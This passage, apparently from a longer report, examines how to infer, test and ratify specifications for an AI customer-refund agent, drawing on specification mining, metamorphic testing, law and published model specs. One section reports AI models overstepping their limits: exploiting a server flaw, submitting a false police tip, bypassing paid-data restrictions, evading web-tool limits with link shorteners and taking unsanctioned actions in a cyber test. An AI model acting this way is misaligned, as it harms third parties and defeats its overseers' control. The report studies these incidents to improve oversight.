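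A tool that compared the help page with the refund code would likewise flag the mismatch between 30 and 45 days, but it couldn't determine which was right. Unlike the two lines in the driver, both figures could be right, since the extra days may be deliberate.

Other beliefs are only probable. If programmers nearly always hold a certain lock when they use a variable, the few exceptions are probably mistakes. Engler and colleagues rank such exceptions with this statistic, where *n* is the number of cases, *e* is the number that follow the rule, and p₀ is an expected rate, which they usually set to 0.9:

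z = (e/n − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

For the refund agent's identity check, *n* is 1,000 and *e* is 940, so z is about 4.2. "Never refund more than $200" holds in 920 runs, so its z is about 2.1. The two rules without exceptions score highest, at about 10.5, but they leave nothing to inspect, so a reviewer working down the list would look first at the 60 refunds without a check and then at the 80 large refunds. Engler and colleagues call perfect fits "relatively uninteresting" for finding bugs, but a specification miner would rank those two rules first.

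When an inferred rule has exceptions, the ranking keeps the rule and flags the exceptions as possible errors, whereas DICE accepts the exceptions and drops the rule. Both approaches assume that something is usually right. Engler and colleagues assume that most programmers are right most of the time, and their method found hundreds of bugs in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems. But the same prompt and model produced all 1,000 of the refund agent's runs, so they don't count as 1,000 independent opinions.

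Engler and colleagues also assume that programmers add things for a reason. If a checker can't find anything that a lock protects, either the checker's analysis is wrong or the code has a serious error. The same reasoning casts doubt on the inferred rule "never escalate", because somebody gave the agent an escalation tool but no logged run contains an escalation. The retailer's 1,000 logs leave out runs that didn't end in a refund, so it would need to check those too. If the tool has never worked in those runs either, it is unnecessary or broken, and calling it once in a test environment would show which.

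### Relations between runs

People can sometimes say how two results should be related even when nobody can say what the right result is. Metamorphic testing checks such relations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the label, whatever the correct label is. If the label does change, at least one of the two labels is wrong.

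*ReliabilityBench* (2026) adapts the idea to agents by comparing the state of the world at the end of each run. Two descriptions of the same meeting should lead to the same booking, even if the agent takes different steps or words its replies differently. For the refund agent, the retailer should also compare whether the identity check took place, because a refund looks the same in the payment system with or without one.

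The retailer could send the agent the same request in a polite version and an angry version. The customer's tone shouldn't matter, whether the retailer wants a check every time or wants to exempt signed-in customers. If the agent skips the check more often for angry customers, the retailer can tell that it has a fault even before settling the policy.

One pair of runs is not enough. If the agent skips the check at random in 6% of runs, two runs of an identical request will differ with probability 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 11%. The retailer would have to run each version many times and compare how often the agent skips the check.

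Rewording a request can't catch "never escalate", because the agent escalates nothing however the customer asks. A relation based on the amount could catch it. Someone at the retailer might be sure that, if only the amount keeps rising, a human should get involved at some point, even if nobody can yet say where. The agent would fail this check because it would approve requests for $12, $900 and $90,000 without escalating any of them. This relation is already a small piece of specification, but it is easier to agree on than an exact threshold.

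A tester can also check the conflict over days using the relation that the agent should do what it tells customers it will do. In one run the tester asks how long customers have to return something, and in another the tester requests a refund on day 40. If the agent quotes 30 days from the help page in the first run but pays the refund in the second, the two runs are inconsistent.

### Comparison with a separately built system

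Two teams that build systems for the same job may make different mistakes. Engler and colleagues compared Linux's many file systems, which must all offer the same functions to the rest of the operating system. They also suggest comparing versions of Unix to see whether they check inputs the same way and return the same error codes. A difference shows where to look for a mistake, though sometimes both behaviours are acceptable.

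The retailer could ask another team to build a second refund agent from the help page, without showing them the first agent's code or logs. On day 40 the first agent would pay and the second would refuse, so comparing them would reveal the conflict over the refund deadline. It might also show that the second agent checks identity in some cases where the first doesn't.

Whether the comparison catches "never escalate" depends on what the two agents share. If the second agent uses the same broken escalation tool, it won't escalate anything either, and the retailer might take their agreement as confirmation. Cho and colleagues found that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's runs more than the model does, so a different language model would not help much here. The second agent needs its own working way to reach a human. Its builders also need a reason to use it, and the help page may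 not give them one.

### Seeded faults

Engineers can also deliberately introduce faults into a system and check whether a specification detects them, as Endres and colleagues did to measure completeness. *SPECMIND* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to help a language model write stronger rules. The model proposes a rule for a function, receives scores for the rule's correctness and completeness, and tries again. On 164 Python problems, 99.4% of the final rules were correct, meaning that they held on the tests, and the rules caught 89.6% of the faulty versions.

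One problem asks for a certain number from a list, or −1 if no such number exists. The model's early rules all allowed −1 without conditions, so a broken function that always returned −1 would have passed. The final rule allowed −1 only when the list contained no suitable number.

Human reviewers miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every returned element to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result always meets those requirements, even when the lists share elements. Automated tests with altered outputs exposed the gap.

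Seeded faults measure how much a rule can detect, but choosing the faults takes judgement. Lahiri notes that they should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems really make. If an engineer makes a version of the refund agent that sends every request to a human, the rule "never escalate" will catch it and look valuable. Le and colleagues count a rule as incorrect if it fails on the original function, so their method also discards rules that would expose an existing fault.

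The retailer would learn more by disabling each of the agent's four tools in turn and rerunning its tests. Disabling the order lookup should cause obvious failures, but disabling the escalation tool would change nothing. That would mean either that none of the tests requires an escalation or that the tool was already broken, and here both may be true.

To test the conflict between the 30-day and 45-day refund limits, an engineer could change the limit in the code from 45 to 30 and rerun the tests. If every test still passes, none covers a refund between day 31 and day 45, so the tests are not evidence for either limit.

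### Putting concrete cases to people

People can say what they want, but the form of the question affects how accurately they answer. TiCoder asks a programmer whether AI-written code should pass a particular test. To choose a useful test, it runs each one on all the candidate programs, counts how many pass and how many fail, and computes:

score = smaller count / larger count

Suppose the candidate refund limits are 14, 30, 45 and 60 days. All four allow a refund on day 10, so asking about day 10 scores 0 and wouldn't help choose between them. Two allow a refund on day 40 and two don't, so asking about day 40 scores 1, and either answer eliminates half the candidates.

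In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, more than half of them from academia. Each programmer did three tasks, and each task offered up to five AI-written programs, at most one of them correct. The share of correct judgements rose from 40% without TiCoder to 84% when participants first decided whether two tests should pass, and they also reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected results themselves, the share was 64%, not significantly better than 40%.

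The mistakes on one task suggest why. People had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the test had proposed it. When someone gives a wrong answer, TiCoder removes every correct program.

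A larger experiment compared judging cases with reading the rules themselves. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, tested a tool called PICK on regular expressions, which are compact rules for which pieces of text to accept. One group of 50 people read four candidate expressions and chose one, or said that none was right. Two other groups of 50 used PICK, which showed them pieces of text and asked whether to accept each one. The share of people who reached the right answer was:

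| Task | Read the rules | Judged cases, rules visible | Judged cases, rules hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of *a* and *b* | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Judging cases helped a great deal on the first and third tasks, but the differences for variable names could easily be due to chance. Even among the 13 people who read the rules and said they regularly used regular expressions, nobody got both the first and third tasks right. PICK also improved accuracy for access-control policies, which are closer to the retailer's rules.

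People misjudge cases too, so PICK removes a candidate only after two judgements against it. In early trials, one judgement was enough to remove a candidate, and many participants eliminated them all. This result can still be useful, as it was for the dates, because it may mean that none of the proposed rules is what the person wants.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical of concrete examples. If someone wants to blur every face in their photos except their own, labelling a picture of a crowd is slow and error-prone. The paper's tool, Socrates, instead asks multiple-choice questions about general behaviour, such as whether a table with several rows for one user should produce one row per user or keep them all. People answered its questions 38% more accurately than those of earlier methods. This conflicts less with the PICK study than it seems to, because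 Socrates often asks what should happen in a small imaginary scene, and PICK also needs cases that people can take in quickly.

Refund requests are usually short enough for either approach. The retailer could ask, "A signed-in customer wants $900 back for an order delivered last week. Should the agent pay at once, verify identity and then pay, or pass the request to a human?" If the answer is "pass it to a human", the inferred rule "never escalate" is wrong. A similar question would settle whether the agent should pay on day 40, provided the person answering has the authority to decide.

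PICK and TiCoder base their questions on cases where the candidates disagree. If every candidate rule came from the logs, none would include an escalation, so neither tool would produce a question about one. The retailer should therefore add an opposite for each mined rule, such as "escalate some refunds", before generating any questions.

### Which checks catch "never escalate"?

Applied to the retailer's three rules and its conflict over days, the checks would probably give these results:

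| Check | Look up the order | Verify identity | Never escalate | 30 or 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for exceptions | Keeps it unless it finds an exception | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps 45 |
| Contradictions and unused parts | Finds nothing | Lists 60 runs to inspect | Catches it through the unused tool | Finds the conflict |
| Relations between runs | Could find requests that skip the lookup | Finds skips that depend on wording | Catches it only with a relation about amounts | Finds it if the agent quotes 30 and pays on day 40 |
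| Separately built system | Probably agrees | May differ on some of the 60 runs | Catches it only if the other system can and does escalate | Finds the conflict |
| Seeded faults | Shows that the rule detects a missing lookup | Shows that the rule detects a missing check | Gives a hint when disabling the tool changes nothing | Shows whether any test covers days 31 to 45 |
| Cases put to people | Can confirm it | Can settle when to check | Catches it if someone asks about a large refund | Can settle it |

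Checking for unused tools is the easiest way to catch the rule "never escalate", and the retailer should do it before asking anyone about large refunds. Otherwise, a manager who thinks the escalation tool works may assume that no cases were escalated because none needed to be, and answer accordingly.

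## Who should write the missing specification?

A manager can say within seconds whether a human should review a $900 refund, but others may disagree. The head of customer service, who wants short queues, might let the agent pay at once. The finance director might want a human to look first, and so might a customer whose account an impostor has used. Before any of these answers can become a rule, someone with the authority to do so has to ratify it, which means recording a decision to adopt, change or reject it.

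The people who know how a system should behave are often not the people with the authority to decide. Subject matter experts in avionics projects know how a product should behave, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk passengers should bear. An engineer who can edit the refund code can change the limit. Whoever typed 45 in effect set the retailer's policy, though probably nobody had given them that job.

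### Seven possible authors

| Possible author | What they know | What they gain | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model tends to behave | Sales and a good reputation | The model, across all its uses |
| Retailer | Its costs, policies and customers | Cheaper and faster refunds | Every refund its agent pays or refuses |
| Customer using the agent | What they need today | The refund | The honesty of the request |
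| Other people affected | Harm that the retailer may not see | Protection from it | Usually nothing |
| Independent assessor | How similar systems have failed | A fee and perhaps more work | The quality of the assessment |
| Regulator | The law and complaints about many firms | Public confidence | Its decisions, to courts and lawmakers |
| AI system | Whatever documents and logs it receives | Nothing obvious | Nothing |

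The retailer has the best claim to write most of the missing rules. It knows what it sells, it loses money on mistaken refunds, and it can change the agent right away. But it gains from rules that make honest refunds hard to get, and customers bear some of the harm when the agent skips an identity check. If an impostor collects the refund on someone else's order, the account owner may spend weeks trying to get the money back.

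Customers should decide some things for themselves, such as whether to take a refund or store credit. But they can't make the final decision on identity checks, because someone impersonating a customer would choose to remove them.

Account owners know what it is like to lose a refund to a stranger, and they have more reason than anyone to care about the checks. But they don't pay for the checks, so they might ask for one on every $5 refund. Most also don't know they are affected until something goes wrong. It seems better to let them, or a consumer group acting for them, object to a draft than to ask them to write it.

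An independent assessor can supply experience and stand up to its customer. Verocel, which certified chips for a military aircraft, refused to support the audits until its customer fixed a timing problem. But an assessor that writes the rules and then checks the agent against them is relying on its own work, so the retailer would need another assessor to judge whether the rules were good.

A regulator can protect people who have no say in the retailer's decisions, and its rules bind competitors too, so a firm doesn't lose business by being careful. But regulators work slowly, and none could sensibly choose a $200 threshold for every shop. They are better at setting minimums. EU law, for instance, gives most online shoppers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase, so a retailer there can consider allowing 30 or 45 days but not seven.

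### How the law fills the gap

The EU, the US and Britain already have different legal rules for what counts as a product's purpose when its maker never stated one clearly.

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as the provider describes it in its technical documentation, its instructions to users, and its advertising and sales claims. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left this definition unchanged. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July.

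A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Using the system yourself counts as putting it into service. So a retailer that had the refund agent built and runs it under its own brand would probably be the provider, and the retailer's documents would determine the agent's purpose.

The definition does not mention logs, so the retailer couldn't argue that because the agent had paid large refunds unseen 80 times, it was intended to do so. An advertisement promising "instant refunds of any amount" would count, even if the head of customer service had never read it.

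The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which depends on the intended purpose, leaves unclear whose intention counts and whether anyone can infer an intention that nobody stated in advance. The definition of intended purpose seems to answer the first question, since it names the provider. The second is harder, because if the instructions, advertising and technical documents don't mention large refunds, the definition gives no other source for the intended purpose.

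Changing the purpose later can also have legal effects. If a provider has had a system assessed for one purpose and an unforeseen change to it alters that purpose, the change counts as a "substantial modification". The refund agent probably doesn't need such an assessment, but an agent that screens job applicants generally does.

US rules for medical devices take more account of conduct. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* gives the text of 21 CFR 801.4 as of July 2026, last revised in 2021. It defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from what they say, the product's design, or the circumstances in which they distribute it, including their knowledge that people use it for a purpose that is neither labelled nor advertised. A company therefore can't avoid responsibility for a use just by leaving it out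 of the leaflet.

The rule makes an exception for devices already lawfully on the market, so a firm does not intend a new use merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. A seller further down the chain who intends a different use from the manufacturer's must supply labelling for it.

If a similar rule covered refund agents, the escalation tool, as part of the agent's design, would be evidence that the retailer meant some refunds to reach a human. The 80 large refunds would be weak evidence against this, because nobody at the retailer knew the tool was broken. The duty on sellers would also fit the retailer, because a company that turns a general-purpose model into a refund agent has given it a new use and should be the one to describe that use.

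Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard depends much less on what anyone intended, so a manufacturer can't lower it by promising less in its instructions.

The retailer could borrow the idea and ask what a careful and competent refund clerk would do. That clerk would surely hesitate before paying $900 to someone who hadn't proved who they were. The comparison works less well for the refund deadline, because careful clerks at different shops correctly apply different deadlines. The standard may also be too lenient for an agent, because an agent that falls for a new trick might repeat the mistake in thousands of conversations within days, while a clerk would make only a few mistakes before a colleague noticed.

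### Who should pay for a gap?

Even a diligent author will leave gaps in a specification. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the goal that people give an AI system to an incomplete contract. People leave contracts incomplete because they can't foresee everything, because writing it all down would cost too much, or because no court could check whether certain conditions held. Laws and customs usually supply the missing terms. A human worker told to carry boxes across a room would walk around a vase in the way, knowing that the employer would want that, but a robot rewarded only for carrying the boxes may knock the vase over.

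On this view, the retailer's silence about $900 refunds does not give the agent permission to pay them. A new employee would look at what shops normally do, or ask. An agent needs to be able to do the same, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that building systems that can draw on unwritten norms is part of the alignment problem.

The comparison doesn't by itself settle who should bear the loss when an agent fills a gap badly. A common principle in the economics of law is to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, and some invented figures show why. Suppose the retailer pays 100,000 refunds a year, of which 8,000 exceed $200. If 0.5% of the large ones go to impostors, at an average of $400, the yearly loss is:

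8,000 × 0.005 × $400 = $16,000

Suppose a rule requiring a human to review every large refund would stop all of these, at $1.50 per review, or $12,000 a year. If the retailer bears the whole loss, adopting the rule saves it a net $4,000 a year. If account owners bear half the loss, the rule still costs the retailer $12,000 but saves it only $8,000, so it has a reason to leave the gap open, even though closing it would make the retailer and account owners better off overall.

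That is a reason to make the retailer pay for most losses caused by gaps in its own rules. But if the model's developer changes the model without notice and the agent stops checking identities, the developer could have prevented the loss more cheaply than the retailer, by giving a warning. And a retailer that pays for every mistaken refund but loses nothing by refusing an honest request will write rules that are too strict.

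Courts often apply a cruder but useful rule from contract law, reading an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. If the help page's 30 days could run from either purchase or delivery, the reading that favours the customer would apply. The retailer can avoid this by adding two words to the page to specify the start date.

### What model developers have already written

The developer of the model behind the retailer's agent may have published an account of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. These documents already fill some of the gaps in the retailer's prompt.

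OpenAI published the latest version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement where their instructions are silent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, the companies that build applications give directions within them, and users direct the work within both. The retailer is therefore one of several authors, and has authority over its customers' instructions but not over OpenAI's.

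Some of OpenAI's defaults would help a refund agent that has a short prompt. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two September 2025 principles for agents. An agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and it should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. A $900 payment is hard to reverse, so the second principle supports some caution, but it doesn't include the figure of $200.

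Defaults can also change without the retailer noticing. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the October version moved the principle on side effects from the highest level, which nobody in a conversation can override, to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may make little practical difference. A retailer whose users are strangers asking for money has a good reason to write its own rule instead of relying on the default.

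Mowshowitz also quotes a passage under which a model may consider what a user would want after more thought, and may raise it with them, but should not treat a predicted decision as one the user has already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from application builders and from itself. By that standard, which bears on every inferred specification, an agent that correctly predicted that the retailer would want a $200 limit should still ask the retailer.

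According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI aims to keep the spec up to about three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so the text describes both what the models do now and what OpenAI is still working towards.

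When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec until they agree. Changing the Spec may be right, since a model can behave sensibly in a case that its writers overlooked. But changing the document to match the behaviour could also make "never escalate a refund" policy at the retailer. Someone should therefore consider the behaviour on its merits, rather than change the document just because it is easier to edit than the model.

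Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for its model, Claude, whereas OpenAI writes mainly for people, who need to be able to debate the rules. The version of 21 January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic's web page for the document describes it as the final authority on what the company wants Claude to be. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. A company that builds an agent on one of these specialised models would have to find out which parts still apply.

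Developers know more than anyone about how their models behave, and the rules they write protect customers even when a retailer is careless. But they can't know the retailer's refund policy, and they are writing for millions of uses at once. The retailer's specification can use the developer's documents as a minimum standard, but it still needs to cover the retailer's own policies.

### Asking the public

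Both companies have asked outsiders for help. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic was using. Anthropic trained a small model on each, and the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language and maths. That was a research model, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

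In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from several countries and found that their views mostly agreed with the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's release notes from that September, this "Collective Alignment" process led to clearer wording in the sections on safety boundaries and truth-seeking, along with several other improvements.

These changes are real but modest. In both cases the public only advised, since the company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. A survey is also better suited to broad values than to the details of one agent's job. Survey respondents could tell the retailer that an agent should be fair, but they could hardly say whether it should pay on day 40.

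The retailer could run a smaller exercise with its own customers. If 2% of customers have had an account misused, a random group of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰). The retailer should therefore invite some of those customers deliberately, since they know the harm that skipping an identity check can cause.

### Letting an AI system write it

An AI system could read every log, prompt and policy in minutes and draft a specification before lunch. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, shows how far this can go. Monperrus prompted a language model to write a specification for a coding agent. The result was 926 words long and described the agent's commands, its constraints, and the cycle in which it calls tools and reads the results. Claude Code turned it into a working program without any manual edits. Monperrus then gave the new agent the same specification,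 and it built another version of itself:

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Here *s* is the specification and F is the process of having an agent implement it. Monperrus checked both programs against *s* by hand, and both satisfied it.

Monperrus concludes from this that people should keep and review the specification rather than the code, because anyone can regenerate the code. A person can read 926 words in under five minutes, which is much faster than reading the program. But mistakes in the specification are also more serious, because they pass into every program built from it.

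The experiment shows that a model can write a specification clear enough to build from. It doesn't show that the specification was right, and Monperrus doesn't describe anyone deciding that it was. A model that drafted the refund agent's specification from the agent's logs might well include "never escalate a refund". Two agents built from that draft would both obey the rule and pass any check against it.

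One of Monperrus's tests for completeness could make this worse. It involves checking whether the specification describes each tool call and error condition in the generated code, and treating anything missing as a gap. That is a good way to find what the author forgot, but the quickest way to close a gap is to write down whatever the code does. The retailer should ask whether anyone wants the behaviour before adding it to the specification.

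It would also help to use different models to write the specification, build the agent and check the result. If one model does all three, a misunderstanding can pass through every step unnoticed. Similarly, Monperrus warns that a compromised model could put the same hidden flaw into every program it generates.

Better models will write better drafts, and they may come to predict what the head of customer service would choose more accurately than the finance director can. OpenAI, in its account of the Model Spec, accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success has an objective test, as in maths, but holds that intelligence alone can't determine which values to trade off. Shops face such a trade-off between quick refunds and safe accounts, and reasoning can't make one answer correct for all of them. Somebody also has to explain the choice to an angry account owner and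 perhaps pay compensation, which an AI system can't do. It can draft the rules and set out the choices, as Reversa did for a cash machine's software, leaving the most serious questions to people.

### Calling an action unintended after the event

Sometimes people have to judge an action before anyone has written the relevant rule. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude had taken on the internet:

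- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have"
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the known cases minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one form that went to a local police department. In it, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about a homicide, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields blank.

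Probably no one had written a rule against giving the police false tips about murders, because practically everyone already agrees that it is wrong. A rule did exist for the data behind a token or a fee, but the website's owner had set it, not Anthropic. The link-shortening case depends on the tool's limits, which somebody presumably chose for a reason, though a limit can also be an accident. In each case, a judge can point to something other than the company's memory of what it intended.

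The refund agent's behaviour is harder to judge in this way. Paying an impostor is plainly bad, but paying a genuine customer $900 without asking a human is normal at some shops and forbidden at others, and we can't work out which kind of shop this is from common sense. If a manager calls those refunds unintended only after one turns out to be fraudulent, the judgement may reflect the loss more than any earlier intention.

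A clear scope, set beforehand, makes the judgement firmer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, about 21%, the model took "unsanctioned" actions, meaning actions beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, but this did not permit everything the access made possible. Similarly, the refund agent's ability to pay $900 shows only that its payment tool has no limit.

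"Scope", however, can refer to an agent's goal or to the means it uses. Assessing other incidents in September 2026, Anthropic called its models' actions misaligned but added that they "remained within a narrow scope", because the models pursued no goal beyond the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop the task. Anthropic was referring to the goal, whereas the problem in the Institute's test was the means. A refund agent that promptly pays an impostor is also still pursuing its goal of paying refunds, so a useful specification has to cover both the goal and the means.

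Who makes these judgements also matters. Anthropic sells the models it was assessing, and it did not name the organisations affected, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check how minor the effects were. An independent report on the Institute's test came out alongside Anthropic's. The retailer could reduce the effect of hindsight by showing reviewers from another department the customer's request and the agent's next step, without the outcome, and asking whether a sensible colleague would have stopped that step. If most would have let it through, the retailer has found a missing rule and should be slow to call the action a breach.

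### What ratification has to record

The retailer can divide the work. An AI system drafts the candidate rules, the head of customer service decides on ordinary service, finance decides on amounts, and a lawyer checks the deadlines against consumer law. Account owners get to comment on the identity check before it takes effect, because they bear much of the risk. For each rule, someone then has to write down what happened. An invented record for large refunds might look like this:

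> The rule is that the agent passes every refund above $200 to a human. The finance director, who is responsible for refund losses, set it on 3 March. The head of customer service disagreed and wanted a limit of $500. The finance director's evidence was 80 logged refunds above $200 that no human had seen, a test call showing that the escalation tool was broken, and an estimate of fraud losses and review costs. She rejected the rule "Never escalate a refund", which held in all 1,000 logs because the tool was broken, and the $500 limit, which would have left most of the expected fraud unreviewed. Customers and staff can send objections to the complaints manager, who replies within 14 days. The next review is on 3 September.

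The entry for who decided should name a person and explain why the decision was theirs to make. "Management approved this" is little help to someone questioning the rule a year later, when the managers involved may have left. In the study of instruction files for coding agents, fewer than one in five files listed an owner or contact.

The record should show what evidence the decision-maker looked at, and which parts of it came from the agent's own behaviour. The 80 refunds are good evidence that the agent doesn't escalate, and the test call shows why. Neither shows that a human ought to see large refunds. That conclusion rests on the estimate of losses and the finance director's judgement, and the record should make this clear so that a later reader knows what to challenge. If the estimate turns out to be wrong, the retailer has to reconsider the limit even though the logs haven't changed.

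People most often leave rejected rules out of the record. If they do, an engineer who mines the old logs again next year will find "never escalate a refund" with 100% support and may propose it as a new discovery. Recording the rejected $500 limit helps if the $200 limit sends too many customers to a human, because the retailer will know that somebody considered a higher limit, why they turned it down, and whom to ask. Recording the disagreement also keeps a close decision from looking unanimous.

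An objection should go to somebody who can change the rule, and preferably not only to the person who made it. The retailer should give the objector reasons for its decision and record the objection even if it keeps the rule. It should also decide in advance what happens while an objection is being considered. If an account owner reports that the agent paid a stranger without an identity check, the retailer can require a check on every refund while it investigates, although this will cause a little delay for everyone else. If a customer objects that the check takes too long, the rule can stay in force until the complaints manager replies.

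## What would a sound assurance argument look like?

Suppose the people with authority at the retailer have decided whether to adopt each candidate rule. Engineers have repaired the escalation tool, changed the code to match the decisions and written the adopted rules into the prompt. Management wants to know whether it can rely on this second version of the agent.

The argument has to persuade several people with different worries. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) describes a structured argument as a record of reasons that helps the parties negotiate towards agreement. At the retailer, the finance director worries about fraud, the head of customer service worries about delays, and an outside reviewer looks for whatever those two have missed. Each should be able to find the step in the argument that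 they doubt.

### The rules and their labels

Each rule needs a provenance label, which shows where the rule came from and whether anyone has ratified it. The retailer's list might look like this:

| Rule | Where it came from | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order before refunding | Logs, 100% support | Head of customer service | Adopted |
| Verify identity before every refund | Logs, 94% support | Head of customer service | Adopted |
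| Pass every refund above $200 to a human | Review of hazards | Finance director | Adopted |
| Never refund more than the customer paid for the order | Review of hazards | Finance director | Adopted |
| Refund only within 30 days of delivery | Help page, in conflict with the code | Head of customer service | Adopted for new orders |
| Never escalate a refund | Logs, 100% support | Finance director | Rejected |

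The order lookup and "never escalate" had the same support in the logs, but the retailer adopted one and rejected the other. Readers of the list can therefore see that a behaviour's support in the logs doesn't mean the retailer approves of it.

The identity check has been reinstated, even though the old agent issued 60 refunds without it. After hearing from account owners, the head of customer service decided not to exempt signed-in customers, because an impostor who has taken over an account is also signed in. Those 60 refunds now count as faults in the old agent.

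The time limit needs a longer record, since two sources disagreed and some customers had benefited from the looser one:

> The agent pays a refund if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery. For orders placed before 1 April, the limit is 45 days. The head of customer service, who is responsible for the returns policy, decided this on 10 March. The help page gave 30 days without a starting point, and the code allowed 45. The engineer who wrote the code confirmed that 45 was a typing error. The head of customer service rejected 45 days for all orders because late returns are hard to resell. An immediate switch to 30 days would have been unfair to customers who had seen the agent pay later than that.

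### Three separate claims

The main claim has to name the agent and its setting:

> Version 2 of the refund agent is fit to handle refund requests from individual customers in the shop's English-language chat until 3 September. It runs on one fixed version of the language model, with the prompt, tools and settings saved on 20 March.

"Fit" is too vague to test, so the retailer breaks it into three claims:

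| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: the rules are complete enough for this use | Every known hazard has a rule or a technical limit, and the rules settle nearly all real requests | The list of hazards, with the names of the people who drew it up, and 300 recent requests that the rules settled |
| Ratification: someone with authority adopted each rule | The people who decided were responsible for the matter and knew which evidence came from the old agent | A record for each of the six decisions, including the rejection |
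| Conformance: the agent breaks a rule in fewer than about 0.1% of requests | Clean runs on typical requests limit how often the agent can break a rule, and nobody used these runs to write the rules | 3,000 new runs without a violation, and tests of the program that checked them |

Saying that the agent "meets its specification" would combine these claims, although each can fail even if the others hold. The old agent always followed the rule "never escalate", but nobody had ratified that rule. If the list had no rule about the total refund for an order, the agent could follow every ratified rule and still refund a customer twice.

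The agent's setting matters as much as its rules. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a "balanced, integrated and grounded" structure that links the ethics of using a system, the safety of the whole system and the safety of the AI model inside it. The paper treats safety as dependent on context and notes that developers of general-purpose models rarely specify that context. Its argument for the whole system covers behaviour inside and outside the defined operating context. A customer who writes in Portuguese, or a company that wants to return 400 chairs, is outside the refund agent's context. The agent should hand both over to a human, and the retailer has to test that handover because customers won't know the agent's limits.

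### Are the rules complete enough?

Nobody can prove that a list of rules covers every request, but the retailer can test its list on real ones. Two employees separately decide 300 randomly chosen recent requests, using only the written rules. A request counts as settled if both reach the same answer. If all 300 are settled, the retailer can be 95% confident that the rules leave fewer than about 1% of such requests unsettled. At 100,000 requests a year, that could still be up to about 1,000 requests, so the agent also needs a default for them, such as asking a human.

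Two employees can agree on an answer that works badly in practice. In an intensive care example from Habli and colleagues, the written procedure requires nurses to have a prescription before they give a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may ask a nurse to give the drug first and write the prescription later. An AI system that always required the prescription first could delay urgent treatment. The retailer should therefore ask its staff how they handled identity checks before it deployed the agent, for instance when a customer couldn't receive a security code because their phone had been stolen.

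### How a learned runway system would meet the Intent property

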